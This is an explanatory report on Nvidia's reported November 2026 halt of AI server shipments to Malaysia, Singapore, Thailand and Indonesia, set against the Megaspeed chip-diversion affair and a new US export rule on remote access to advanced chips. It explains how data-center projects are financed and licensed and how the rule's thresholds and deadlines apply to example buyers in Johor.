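# Effects of Nvidia's November 2026 Shipment Halt on Data-Center Projects in Southeast Asia

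## How AI data centers in Southeast Asia were built, and who rented them

In late November 2026, Nvidia, the American company whose chips do most of the world's AI computing, reportedly told server makers to stop shipping machines with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Financial Times reported the halt on November 26. The region was in the middle of a building boom, and some data centers were already renting out servers while others had only land and a power contract.

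The halt came at the end of a month with several other disruptions. Early in November a scandal broke around Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over it on November 12. A new US export rule (the November rule) took effect on November 19 and requires, among other things, a license for sending advanced chips to five named countries. About November 24 the US government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that bankers were describing stalled loans as early as November 13. The first reports of the halt came almost two weeks later. A project that stalled in November may therefore have stalled because of the scandal, the rule, the blacklisting or the halt, though the date of the report often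 rules out some of these causes.

### From a plot of land to the first rent

A data center is a building full of computers, with the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Many in Southeast Asia do ordinary work; *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) mentions social media and e-commerce. In an AI data center, most servers carry graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia is the main supplier of these chips.

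The building and the servers in an AI data center often belong to different companies. A data-center operator secures the land and electricity, puts up the building and leases out finished halls. An AI cloud company rents a hall, fills it with its own servers and sells computing time on them to customers who may be in another country. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report of one such arrangement in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water from Singapore. According to the report, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rented space in a building owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, and ran Nvidia chips there whose computing power it rented to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The largest American cloud companies can own both the building and the servers.

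Developers need to secure electricity first, because a data center earns nothing without a grid connection. The research firm BMI expects grid connections to limit Malaysian projects more than power generation does, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026). The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, plans to spend 43 billion ringgit on its grid, but a major upgrade typically takes five to ten years. A Shanghai-based manager who used to run a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may have contracted for large amounts of power ahead of demand to fix the price, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. The manager said operators reckoned that the profit could exceed the penalty for unused power. This is one anonymous person's account, but the incentive is plausible.

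The operator also needs permission. By mid-September 2026, Malaysia's Data Centre Task Force, the federal body that vets projects, had received more than 40 applications that year to open or expand data centers, as The Star reported in *Data centre task force receives over 40 applications in 2026* (2026). Applicants now have to show their own sources of power and water before they can connect to the grid. Johor also increasingly requires renewable energy for approval, and in late 2025 it banned two types of data center that use especially large amounts of water, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

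The building and its cooling come next. Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50-megawatt data center uses as much electricity as 22,000 households and as much water as 2,200, so operators compete partly on using less of both. Japan's NTT plans a closed cooling circuit in Johor, and China's ZDATA cools with treated wastewater, AsiaOne found. The cooling design also depends on the choice of chip. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, is a cabinet in which 72 GPUs work as one machine, and it gives off so much heat that it needs liquid cooling. An operator who has plumbed a hall for such cabinets is counting on their delivery.

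Still, a builder can finish all of this without any Nvidia servers on site. The AI cloud company needs them at the next step, when it is due to fill the hall. A Malaysian investment banker told Teoh that data-center companies still saw more demand than supply, but that without GPUs "you can't even offer any compute". An empty hall with power and water has very little value to a tenant who promised AI computing to somebody else, though it has some value to one who runs ordinary servers, at a lower rent and perhaps after a refit.

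These projects usually need two separate loans. The operator borrows from banks for the land, building and plant, and the banks look mainly at the signed leases that will provide the money to repay them. The AI cloud company borrows separately for the servers, often a larger sum, and these lose value quickly as newer chips come out. If the servers aren't delivered, the lease determines who loses money first. If rent starts when the hall is ready, the cloud company pays for an empty room, and the operator still gets paid as long as its tenant stays solvent. If rent starts when the servers are running, the operator goes unpaid, and the risk that it will default on its bank loan rises immediately. A project that has only land and a power contract doesn't need servers yet, but it may be unable to get a bank loan for the building.

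Data-center projects were often delayed before November 2026. The property consultancy JLL estimates that 57% of projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025, and lists grid connections, equipment and local objections among the causes. A late project in Johor is therefore weak evidence of a chip shortage unless someone involved gives that as the reason.

### Why Chinese demand moved south

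Singapore was the region's first data-center hub. After a decade of building had strained its land, water and power, the government stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022. The overflow went mostly to neighboring Johor, where land was cheaper and power was affordable. AsiaOne put the resulting investment in Johor at about $35 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba all came.

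The Chinese companies had a second reason. The United States has barred them from importing the most advanced AI chips since 2022, but the ban did not cover using those chips over a network while they were lawfully in another country. A Chinese company could not bring a top Nvidia server to Shanghai, but it could rent the same server in Johor, send its data there and get the results back. Mustaffa describes this as a loophole that Washington is now moving to close. That is fair given the ban's purpose, but renting was legal, which matters for judging the projects that relied on it. It also differs from diversion, in which someone buys controlled chips lawfully and then passes them to a user or country that is not allowed to have them.

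Local rules made renting easy. Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips and does not make data centers disclose their final users, Teoh reports. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, but this anti-smuggling measure does not restrict remote use. The region's governments also promoted their willingness to deal with both the United States and China. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, counts this professed neutrality as part of the region's appeal because it let Chinese customers use American hardware in a third country.

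The Chinese share of demand is hard to determine because nobody has to report it. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia lets its cloud partners do no more than 49% of their business with Chinese customers. The two figures are close but measure different things, since the first is a guess about all of Malaysia's data centers, including those not used for AI, and the second is a limit on each partner company. If the guess is roughly right, either many partners were near their limit or a good deal of Chinese computing ran with companies outside the partner program.

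Investment statistics don't settle the question either, because an investor's nationality is weak evidence of who rents the servers in a building. In the first nine months of 2026, the United States was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia across all industries, with about RM60 billion of approved projects, while China and Singapore had around RM38 billion each. Some of the Singaporean money may also have come indirectly from China. Chinese firms have set up in Singapore to reduce their exposure to US-China tension, a practice known as "Singapore-washing" (AsiaOne, *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia*, 2026).

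### How much exists, and how much is planned

On November 4, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that the country had 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. The energy ministry forecasts that the whole country will need 22,500 megawatts in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026), and it expects data centers to account for 11% of the country's power use that year. The minister's total must therefore be what the 117 would draw if all of them were built to full size and running at full capacity. By Tan's count, 55 of them were operating in November.

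In a second official count, only one of the 27 projects the task force had approved by July 2026 was operating, and the other 26 were under construction. The figures come from a parliamentary answer that the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞 relayed in *馬來西亞資料中心核准27案，只有1座開始營運* (2026). Sixteen of the 27 are in Johor and ten are in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur. Presumably the 27 are the newer projects, and the rest of the 117 were approved by earlier routes.

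| What the figure measures | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, existing capacity (industry estimate) | about 1,400 MW | November 2026 | Teoh |
| Malaysia, maximum demand of all 117 data centers, built or not | about 23,500 MW | November 2026 | Mustaffa |
| Malaysia, data centers in operation | 55 of 117 | November 2026 | Tan |
| Malaysia, task-force projects in operation | 1 of 27 | July 2026 | 蕃新聞 |
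| Johor, existing capacity (an eighth of the planned total) | about 900 MW | July 2026 | AsiaOne |
| Johor, planned capacity, including projects under construction | 7,000 MW | July 2026 | AsiaOne |

The Johor figures come from JLL and seem the most useful of the set because they use the same method for existing and planned capacity. BMI is more cautious. It expects Johor's new data centers to need about 30 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2031, an average of about 3,400 megawatts, or about half of JLL's planned total. The gap is partly because data centers rarely run at full power, and perhaps also because BMI doubts that every planned project will be built.

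Data centers' actual electricity consumption is growing fast from a modest base. They used a record 9.3% of Malaysia's electricity in the second week of August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026).

Promised investment has also exceeded what was delivered. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment as a data-center hub since 2021. Data centers made up RM1.25 billion of approved investment in 2021, or 0.4% of the total. In the first nine months of 2026, data centers and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) across 86 projects, or 35.2% of the RM350.4 billion of approvals that Xinhua reported in *Malaysia's approved investments rise 20.7 pct in first 9 months of 2026* (2026).

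Teoh puts approvals for the first half of 2026 at RM95.8 billion, 43.9% of all approvals in those months. That leaves about RM28 billion for July to September, or roughly a fifth of that quarter's total, assuming that the two figures cover the same kinds of project. A single large campus can greatly change a quarter's total. Still, the slowdown started before Megaspeed was front-page news, so chips probably don't explain the whole drop between the first half of 2026 and the last months of the year.

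The 27 approved task-force projects carry an estimated investment of RM225.97 billion. *Pelaburan pusat data RM225.97 bilion dijangka jana 4,053 pekerjaan* (Sumali, 2026) puts the expected jobs at 4,053, or about RM56 million of investment per job. Companies will spend much of that sum only when they buy equipment, and because 26 of the 27 sites are still under construction, a large share of the purchases probably lies ahead. Some of the boom already shows in central bank data for the second quarter of 2026, cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Construction grew 6.5% that quarter, and demand from data centers helped services grow 5.9%.

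The November reporting has far more detailed data on Malaysia than on its neighbors. Singapore's market is older and shorter of space, and since the moratorium much of its role has been as a place where companies register and sign contracts for servers located elsewhere. Thailand is at an earlier stage. In July, an analyst at the property firm Savills told AsiaOne of rising interest there, with larger campuses going up in the south, and thought that stricter vetting in Malaysia might send more business to Thailand. Indonesia is involved mainly as the home of a Megaspeed subsidiary. Any regional total in megawatts based on this reporting would be guesswork. The effects of the halt are also best documented in Malaysia, but they were not necessarily worst there.

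### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, one such AI cloud company, began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, according to company filings that AsiaOne cites. On its website, it offered customers Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and HGX H100 systems. Besides Speedmatrix in Malaysia, it had subsidiaries in Thailand and Indonesia, so it had a presence in all four countries that the halt later covered.

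US authorities suspect Megaspeed of helping China get Nvidia chips that it is not allowed to import. The company says its business is lawful. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, US agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive, Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

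Nvidia had stopped supplying new chips directly to Megaspeed about 17 months before the halt. Any effect the Megaspeed affair had on other companies' projects in November 2026 came from fear of what lenders, customers and Washington would do next.

Singapore is investigating under its own laws. It does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it does prosecute people who lie to suppliers or officials in Singapore. Its police said in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed over suspected breaches of domestic law. They later found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations in server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Singapore has barred her from returning, and investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Washington stressed the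 joint inspection in its statement of November 16, 2026, but Singapore had said four days earlier that it got limited information or help from the Americans. *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months*, a CBS News report, cites sources who said Singapore kept her passport for eight months while it sought that help.

The affair became more than an export-law matter in early November 2026, when news organizations reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, whom some US authorities suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the evidence so far pointed to someone who shared information, rather than a trained spy. Beijing rejects the allegation, and Reuters could not verify the reports of espionage. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12. Megaspeed said the same day that it was examining its own chip export practices,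 according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). On November 15, it said Alice Huang had left the company in August 2025.

Speedmatrix was awkward for data centers because it was still a tenant in Malaysian buildings. Johari said on November 10 that the company was not under investigation because Malaysia had neither credible evidence nor a formal request from abroad. Three days later, his ministry said this did not clear the company and that it was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country. The ministry had not published an answer by about November 24, when the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, its parent company Swiftdata and five related firms, including Speedmatrix.

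## What the US export rule requires of a data center

The November rule applies to anyone who sends advanced AI chips to Southeast Asia. It took effect about five days before the blacklisting of Megaspeed, which applies to seven companies. A data center in Johor may need no licenses, one or two under the rule, depending on who buys the servers and who will rent them.

BIS (2026) announced the rule in a press release dated November 15 and said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. BIS therefore has to run a licensing system that others designed. It published the text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), in the Federal Register on November 19, and the rule took effect the same day. It is an "interim final rule", which binds companies at once and lets the public comment afterwards. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on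 sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual notice period.

Only the two licenses matter to most data centers. The rest of the rule tightens checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for designers in restricted places. It also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS never enforced.

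### The destination license

The destination license covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to one of these countries, whether separately or inside servers, needs BIS's approval first, regardless of how the chips will be used. Before November 19, BIS did not enforce this requirement for the five countries, so a Malaysian company with Malaysian customers could buy Nvidia's best servers without anyone seeking US approval.

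The license applies to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which give the goods to a new user or put them to a new use inside the same country. US law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, and BIS kept the worldwide scope of that provision, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A server with such chips that is assembled in Taiwan and shipped to Johor therefore needs a license even if it never enters the United States. A used server also needs one when one Malaysian company sells it to another.

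Whoever ships or transfers the goods, usually a server maker or distributor, must get the license. The buyer supplies information about itself and its customers. A project in Johor can therefore have its land, power and building ready and still depend on an application that another company has to file.

Buyers are exempt from the license requirement if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States, as long as the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. A Japanese or German cloud company that wants to equip a data hall in Johor needs a license just as a Malaysian one does, even though Japan and Germany are US allies.

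Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering an American "ultimate consignee" or "end user", roughly the company that receives the goods or the one that ultimately uses them. Under that description, a Malaysian AI cloud company that buys servers to rent them all to one American customer could use the exclusion if a customer who only rents computing power counts as the end user. But US regulators have traditionally treated the company that runs the servers as their user, so it would be risky to order servers on the assumption that the American customer qualifies without asking BIS.

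BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case (EconoTimes, *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers*, 2026). The usual alternative for sensitive goods is a "presumption of denial", under which BIS assumes it will refuse and the applicant must persuade it otherwise. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had replaced that presumption with case-by-case review in January for certain chips going to China and Macau. So a Malaysian company buying for Malaysian customers now formally gets the same kind of review as a Chinese company buying those chips. BIS may well treat the Malaysian company more favorably in practice, but case-by-case review doesn't guarantee it.

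The phrase also doesn't set a date. Federal regulations tell the agencies to settle a license application within 90 days, but time spent waiting for more information may not count toward that limit. A license requirement is not a ban, but it has nearly the same effect on a buyer whose data hall is ready in December and whose license doesn't arrive until March.

### The remote-access license

Whether a shipment needs the remote-access license depends on who will use the computing power, wherever in the world the data center is. Section 744.24 of the US export regulations now requires the license when a company ships covered chips and knows that they are going to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. That group is the list of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China (with Hong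 Kong), Iran and North Korea. China is the one that matters commercially for a data center in Southeast Asia.

Under the official text, these restrictions apply to data centers "wherever located" if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in an embargoed country. A Kuala Lumpur subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore counts as Chinese, regardless of its local registration. Johnson described the restrictions much more narrowly, as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries.

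The headquarters test comes from an older control on owning chips. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even for its data center in another country. The retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether this requirement still applied, but BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did, according to a legal alert, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). A Chinese company that wanted top Nvidia chips in Johor therefore had a strong reason to rent them from somebody else. BIS calls the new license requirement "a logical extension of existing controls", since it applies the headquarters test to renters as well as owners.

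The US export regulations define "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. They allow officials to infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker can therefore be treated as knowing about a Chinese tenant without having seen a signed lease. For example, if a small company with no visible local customers and a mostly Chinese-language website orders 2,000 GPUs, a supplier who asks no questions could be found to have knowledge.

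BIS also expects data centers and chip exporters to check their customers thoroughly and to find out whether anyone in the listed places owns or controls those customers, even through other companies. This is difficult when a customer's founders moved its registration from Shanghai to Singapore two years ago. The company may really be headquartered in Singapore, which would put it outside the license requirement. But the supplier has to find out where the company is run and whether it has a parent company, and bears part of the penalty if it gets this wrong.

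Morrison Foerster notes that whether a sale breaks the rule depends on what the seller knew at the time. A distributor who sold servers in good faith to a company with Malaysian customers doesn't break the rule if that company later signs up a Chinese customer. The duty then passes to whoever is changing the use. BIS names the owner or operator of the data center, "or other party making the transfer", whether or not that party was involved in the original sale.

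This wording fits an American cloud company that owns both the building and the servers better than it fits the usual arrangement in Johor, where a data-center operator runs the building and an AI cloud company runs the servers. The cloud company is clearly responsible for a new Chinese customer, because it controls the servers and signs the contract. The operator may never learn who logs in and could fairly argue that it transfers nothing. But the text explicitly mentions operators, so a careful one will probably start asking its tenants about their customers.

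Chips used for commercial recommender systems, which choose the video or product a user sees next, are exempt. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat than other uses. According to EconoTimes, the computing must be used exclusively for recommender systems, and the company must meet reporting requirements. A Chinese shopping app could therefore rent 1,000 chips in Johor to rank its products, but it would lose the exemption if it also used them to train a chatbot. Even for exempt uses, a Malaysian company would still need a destination license to bring in the chips.

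Two further provisions make the license harder to avoid. Many US export controls exempt a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. This rule has no such exemption, so a foreign-made server containing a controlled chip is still covered. The rule also adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as one system. If a company rents a Chinese customer 400 H100 chips in Johor and another 400 in Thailand, and runs the two sites as a single cluster, the total is 800 chips, enough to require a license.

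### What 12,000,000 TPP means in chips

The remote-access license applies above a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about half as many 16-bit ones, so its TPP is about 15,832 either way.

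Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so 757 H100s stay below the threshold and 758 exceed it.

TPP uses a chip's "dense" performance figure. Nvidia's data sheets often print a "sparsity" figure, which is twice as high and applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the data. When a chip has different results for different kinds of arithmetic, the highest one counts. This rule matters for the GB300, which Nvidia tuned for 4-bit operations. The table uses Nvidia's published dense figures, rounded for the two newest chips.

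| Nvidia GPU | Dense operations per second | Bits per operation | TPP | GPUs needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 624 trillion | 8 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 trillion | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| GPU in a GB200 NVL72 cabinet | 5,000 trillion | 8 | 40,000 | 301 |
| GPU in a GB300 NVL72 cabinet | 15,000 trillion | 4 | 60,000 | 201 |

At 72 GPUs per cabinet, four GB200 cabinets stay under the threshold and five exceed it. Three GB300 cabinets are enough to exceed it.

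This is a small amount of equipment. Five GB200 cabinets draw roughly 0.6 megawatts, while developers in Johor often plan 50 megawatts or more for a single data center. The threshold stays at 12,000,000 while chips get faster, so a Chinese customer can rent fewer chips without a license with each generation.

BIS wrote that it wanted to control computing at a level that can be used for "training or running" advanced models. Leading AI companies train their largest models on tens of thousands of chips or more. A cluster of 758 H100s is far too small for that, but it could train smaller models or run a large one for many users. The threshold therefore makes more sense as a limit on useful AI computing in general than as a limit on frontier training.

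The threshold applies to the computing power available to Chinese customers, not to the data center's total capacity. A center with 10,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese company is below the line. It is less clear how the threshold applies if the center rents 500 each to two unrelated Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster writes of access by "companies", which suggests adding the two together, while the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the threshold as computing provided to "an entity". A cautious operator would add them together. Otherwise a large Chinese business could be split into small contracts, which BIS is unlikely to have intended.

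Another difficulty is that TPP measures how fast a chip can work and doesn't account for how long anyone uses it. A customer who rents 800 H100s for a weekend has the same TPP as one who rents them for three years. Cloud companies sell a lot of computing by the hour and move customers between sets of chips as demand changes. They would need to track the total TPP that Chinese customers can reach at any moment, which an ordinary billing system may not show.

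### Four buyers in Johor

The two licenses are easier to tell apart with examples. The four buyers below are invented, and all the chips are H100s.

| Buyer | Destination license | Remote-access license |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company filling its own hall | No, if the supplier files the required reports | No |
| Malaysian AI cloud company with local customers | Yes | No |
| The same Malaysian company, leasing 1,000 chips to a Chinese firm | Yes | Yes |
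| Existing center that already leases 1,000 chips to a Chinese firm | No, for chips already installed | Yes, by February 17, 2027 |

The US cloud company has the easiest position, but only because of who its customers are. The US-headquarters exclusion removes the need for a destination license but doesn't cover remote access. If the company later rented 1,000 of its Johor chips to a firm from Beijing, it would need a remote-access license.

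The Malaysian company with local customers must wait for a license even though it has done nothing the US government objects to. Ordering fewer than 758 chips doesn't remove this requirement, because the 12,000,000 threshold applies to the remote-access license. The company's suppliers will also want to know who its customers are. If a customer it considered local turns out to be a subsidiary of a Chinese group and rents enough chips, the company will be in the same position as the third buyer in the table.

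For that third buyer, 1,000 H100s total 15.8 million TPP, well over the threshold. A supplier who knows about the Chinese lease must meet both requirements before shipping. If the Chinese customer appears only after the chips have arrived, the Malaysian company must get a remote-access license before it starts the service. Its original destination license probably won't cover the new use either, since BIS would have granted it on the basis of local customers. The company would not need a remote-access license if it leased 700 chips instead of 1,000, leased 1,000 older A100s, or restricted the chips to recommender systems and filed the reports. New chips would still need a destination license in each case.

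The existing center doesn't have to return its chips. The destination license doesn't apply to them because they aren't crossing a border or changing hands. But the center needs a remote-access license to keep serving its Chinese customer, and if it wants to add 500 chips for that customer, the new shipment needs both licenses. An operator in this position might reasonably put off any expansion until it knows how BIS has ruled on the existing service.

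None of the four needs a license to buy land, pour concrete or install a cooling system. The rule applies when servers arrive or a new customer gets access to them. A developer may still lose its tenant or bank loan before then, but the cause would be expectations about future licenses.

### The deadlines

Three periods began on November 19, 2026. The shortest, which ends on December 19, is for goods already in transit. Morrison Foerster describes a 30-day "savings clause" that lets qualifying shipments finish their journey under the old rules, subject to conditions. The clause can help with servers that were on a ship or plane when the rule took effect, but not with those still in the factory, even if a customer had already ordered and paid for them.

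Comments are due by January 19, 2027. BIS can revise the rule after reading them, but it doesn't have to, and the rule stays in force in the meantime.

The last deadline is for data centers that were already providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies before the rule came out. They have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. According to Johnson's report, the 90 days apply to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but under the official text they apply to existing computing services. A Malaysian company that was waiting for new servers on November 19 had no grace period.

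The rule requires a center to "obtain" its license within 90 days, so applying on day 89 would not be enough. A review can itself take 90 days, so a center that waited until mid-December to apply could easily miss the deadline because of the review time alone.

A center that misses the date and carries on will "face future export restrictions". This threat is unusual because companies that ship goods without a required license normally face fines or prosecution. BIS seems to be warning that it could cut a center off from new chips, and probably from replacements for broken ones. That could be worse than a fine for an AI cloud company that expects to buy a new generation of servers every few years.

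### Objections to the rule, and BIS's reasons

BIS justifies the remote-access license by what China could do with rented computing power. It lists more effective weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation among the military and intelligence uses of advanced AI. It also argues in its press release that restricting chip shipments to China has little effect if Chinese companies can use the same chips in a third country. This argument is hard to dispute on its own terms, because a model trained in Johor can be sent to Beijing over the internet and is as useful there as one trained in China.

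The case for the destination license is weaker, at least as BIS has presented it. BIS wrote that the five countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for this. The article also asks how much of the problem new licenses would solve, compared with better enforcement of existing controls.

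BIS didn't set out the evidence, but some of it is public. Megaspeed had operations in all four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and Malaysia's light rules on chip imports would make diversion hard to notice. But the case against Megaspeed was still only a suspicion in November, and it doesn't explain why Brazil is on the list.

The Megaspeed case can be used to argue for or against requiring a license by destination. Sending the chips on to China without a license was already illegal, so if Megaspeed did so, the problem was a lack of inspectors who could find out. But Megaspeed also grew as fast as it did without any American official having to approve a purchase in advance. A destination license would have given BIS a reason to ask who the customers were before the servers left the factory. That would help only if BIS had enough staff to ask properly, and the rule burdens every non-American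 buyer in five countries either way.

The commerce secretary can also add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the US export-control system. A developer who moves a project from Johor to an unlisted country to avoid the destination license would risk that country being added before the servers arrive.

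Another complaint is that companies can't tell exactly what they must do. Morrison Foerster says the industry should comment on the threshold and on the method of adding up linked data centers. It also suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. BIS has provided some guidance in its answers to frequently asked questions. But these answers explain how the agency currently reads its rule, and it can change them more easily than the rule itself, so a lender deciding on a ten-year loan would want something firmer.

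The sharpest legal dispute is over the status of data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about them "significant but contestable." Companies had good reason to think the practice was lawful. According to Wiley's alert, BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. Wiley concludes that before the November rule, US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in places that could not import the chips.

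BIS's best reply may be to distinguish the service from the shipment. The old opinions dealt with selling computing power, not with a company that buys chips because a Chinese customer has asked it to, and perhaps paid it to. In the new rule, BIS describes the existing license requirement as covering shipments "for" entities headquartered in China, a word that could be read to include chips bought on a Chinese tenant's behalf. On that reading, some earlier projects needed a license when their servers arrived, even though renting out the servers was legal. The reading is open to challenge because a Malaysian company that owned and ran every server itself could still have broken the law through its choice of customer, and the 2009 opinion had seemed to allow something close to that arrangement.

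A data center that applies for a remote-access license has to tell BIS how much computing it sells to Chinese companies, and probably since when. If the earlier service was lawful, the disclosure is routine. If BIS maintains that the chips needed a license when they were first shipped, the application could become evidence against the applicant or its supplier. Some centers may decide it is safer to end their Chinese contracts before the February 17 deadline than to apply.

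## What Nvidia stopped, and what is known about it

From November 19, 2026, server makers needed a US license to send Nvidia's best chips to most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A week later, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers not to ship to those countries at all. Nearly everything publicly known about the halt comes from that article, and it leaves open several points that matter to data centers waiting for servers.

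### The Financial Times report

The newspaper cited three unnamed people familiar with the matter. Companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips, such as the American firms Dell and Supermicro, had told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. Nvidia and its partners were still working through the new export controls, and it was unclear whether the halt would be temporary, according to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

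None of the three companies confirmed this. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) reports that Nvidia declined to comment and that Dell and Supermicro did not respond. Reuters contacted all three outside office hours and got no immediate reply. The companies didn't deny the report, and many buyers could have contradicted it, so it is probably broadly correct. But the wire stories don't independently confirm it. Reuters relayed the Financial Times's report, as did AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026).

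The retellings differ on which machines Nvidia stopped shipping. Reuters describes servers containing Nvidia's chips, while TechSpot describes machines built around Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. TechSpot's version seems more likely because the November rule covers only advanced chips.

The accounts also give no date for Nvidia's instruction. Reuters places it after the rule took effect, so a buyer could have heard from Dell at any time between about November 19 and November 26. A delay reported on November 22 could therefore be due to the halt, even though the halt was not yet public, but a delay reported on November 13 almost certainly had another cause.

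### Where the orders stopped

Nvidia sells its chips to computer manufacturers, which combine them with other companies' components and supply the finished systems to data centers and cloud providers. Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang described this chain to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. For example, if a Malaysian AI cloud company orders 100 servers from Supermicro, Supermicro gets the GPUs from Nvidia, assembles and tests the machines, and ships them to Johor, where the buyer installs them in a rented hall. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang's testimony that the computers often sit uninstalled in their boxes for weeks or months.

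The halt stopped shipments from Supermicro to Johor. If the machines were already built, Nvidia had probably sold the chips and was holding up goods it no longer owned. The reports don't explain how it could do this. Its contracts with server makers may restrict resale, but it may not need them to, since a server maker that ignored Nvidia's wishes could expect fewer chips next time.

Nvidia had already asked the same companies, Supermicro and Dell, in late 2024 to check that buyers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), which cites The Information. It later drew up a "white list" of approved Asian buyers after tougher checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. More than half of its previous customers there failed the checks, The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* reports. Many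 of those that failed were AI cloud companies, and they could reapply after making changes, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*.

The November halt was much less selective. The accounts mention no exception for buyers on the white list, so a Malaysian cloud company that had passed Nvidia's checks was apparently treated the same as one that had failed them.

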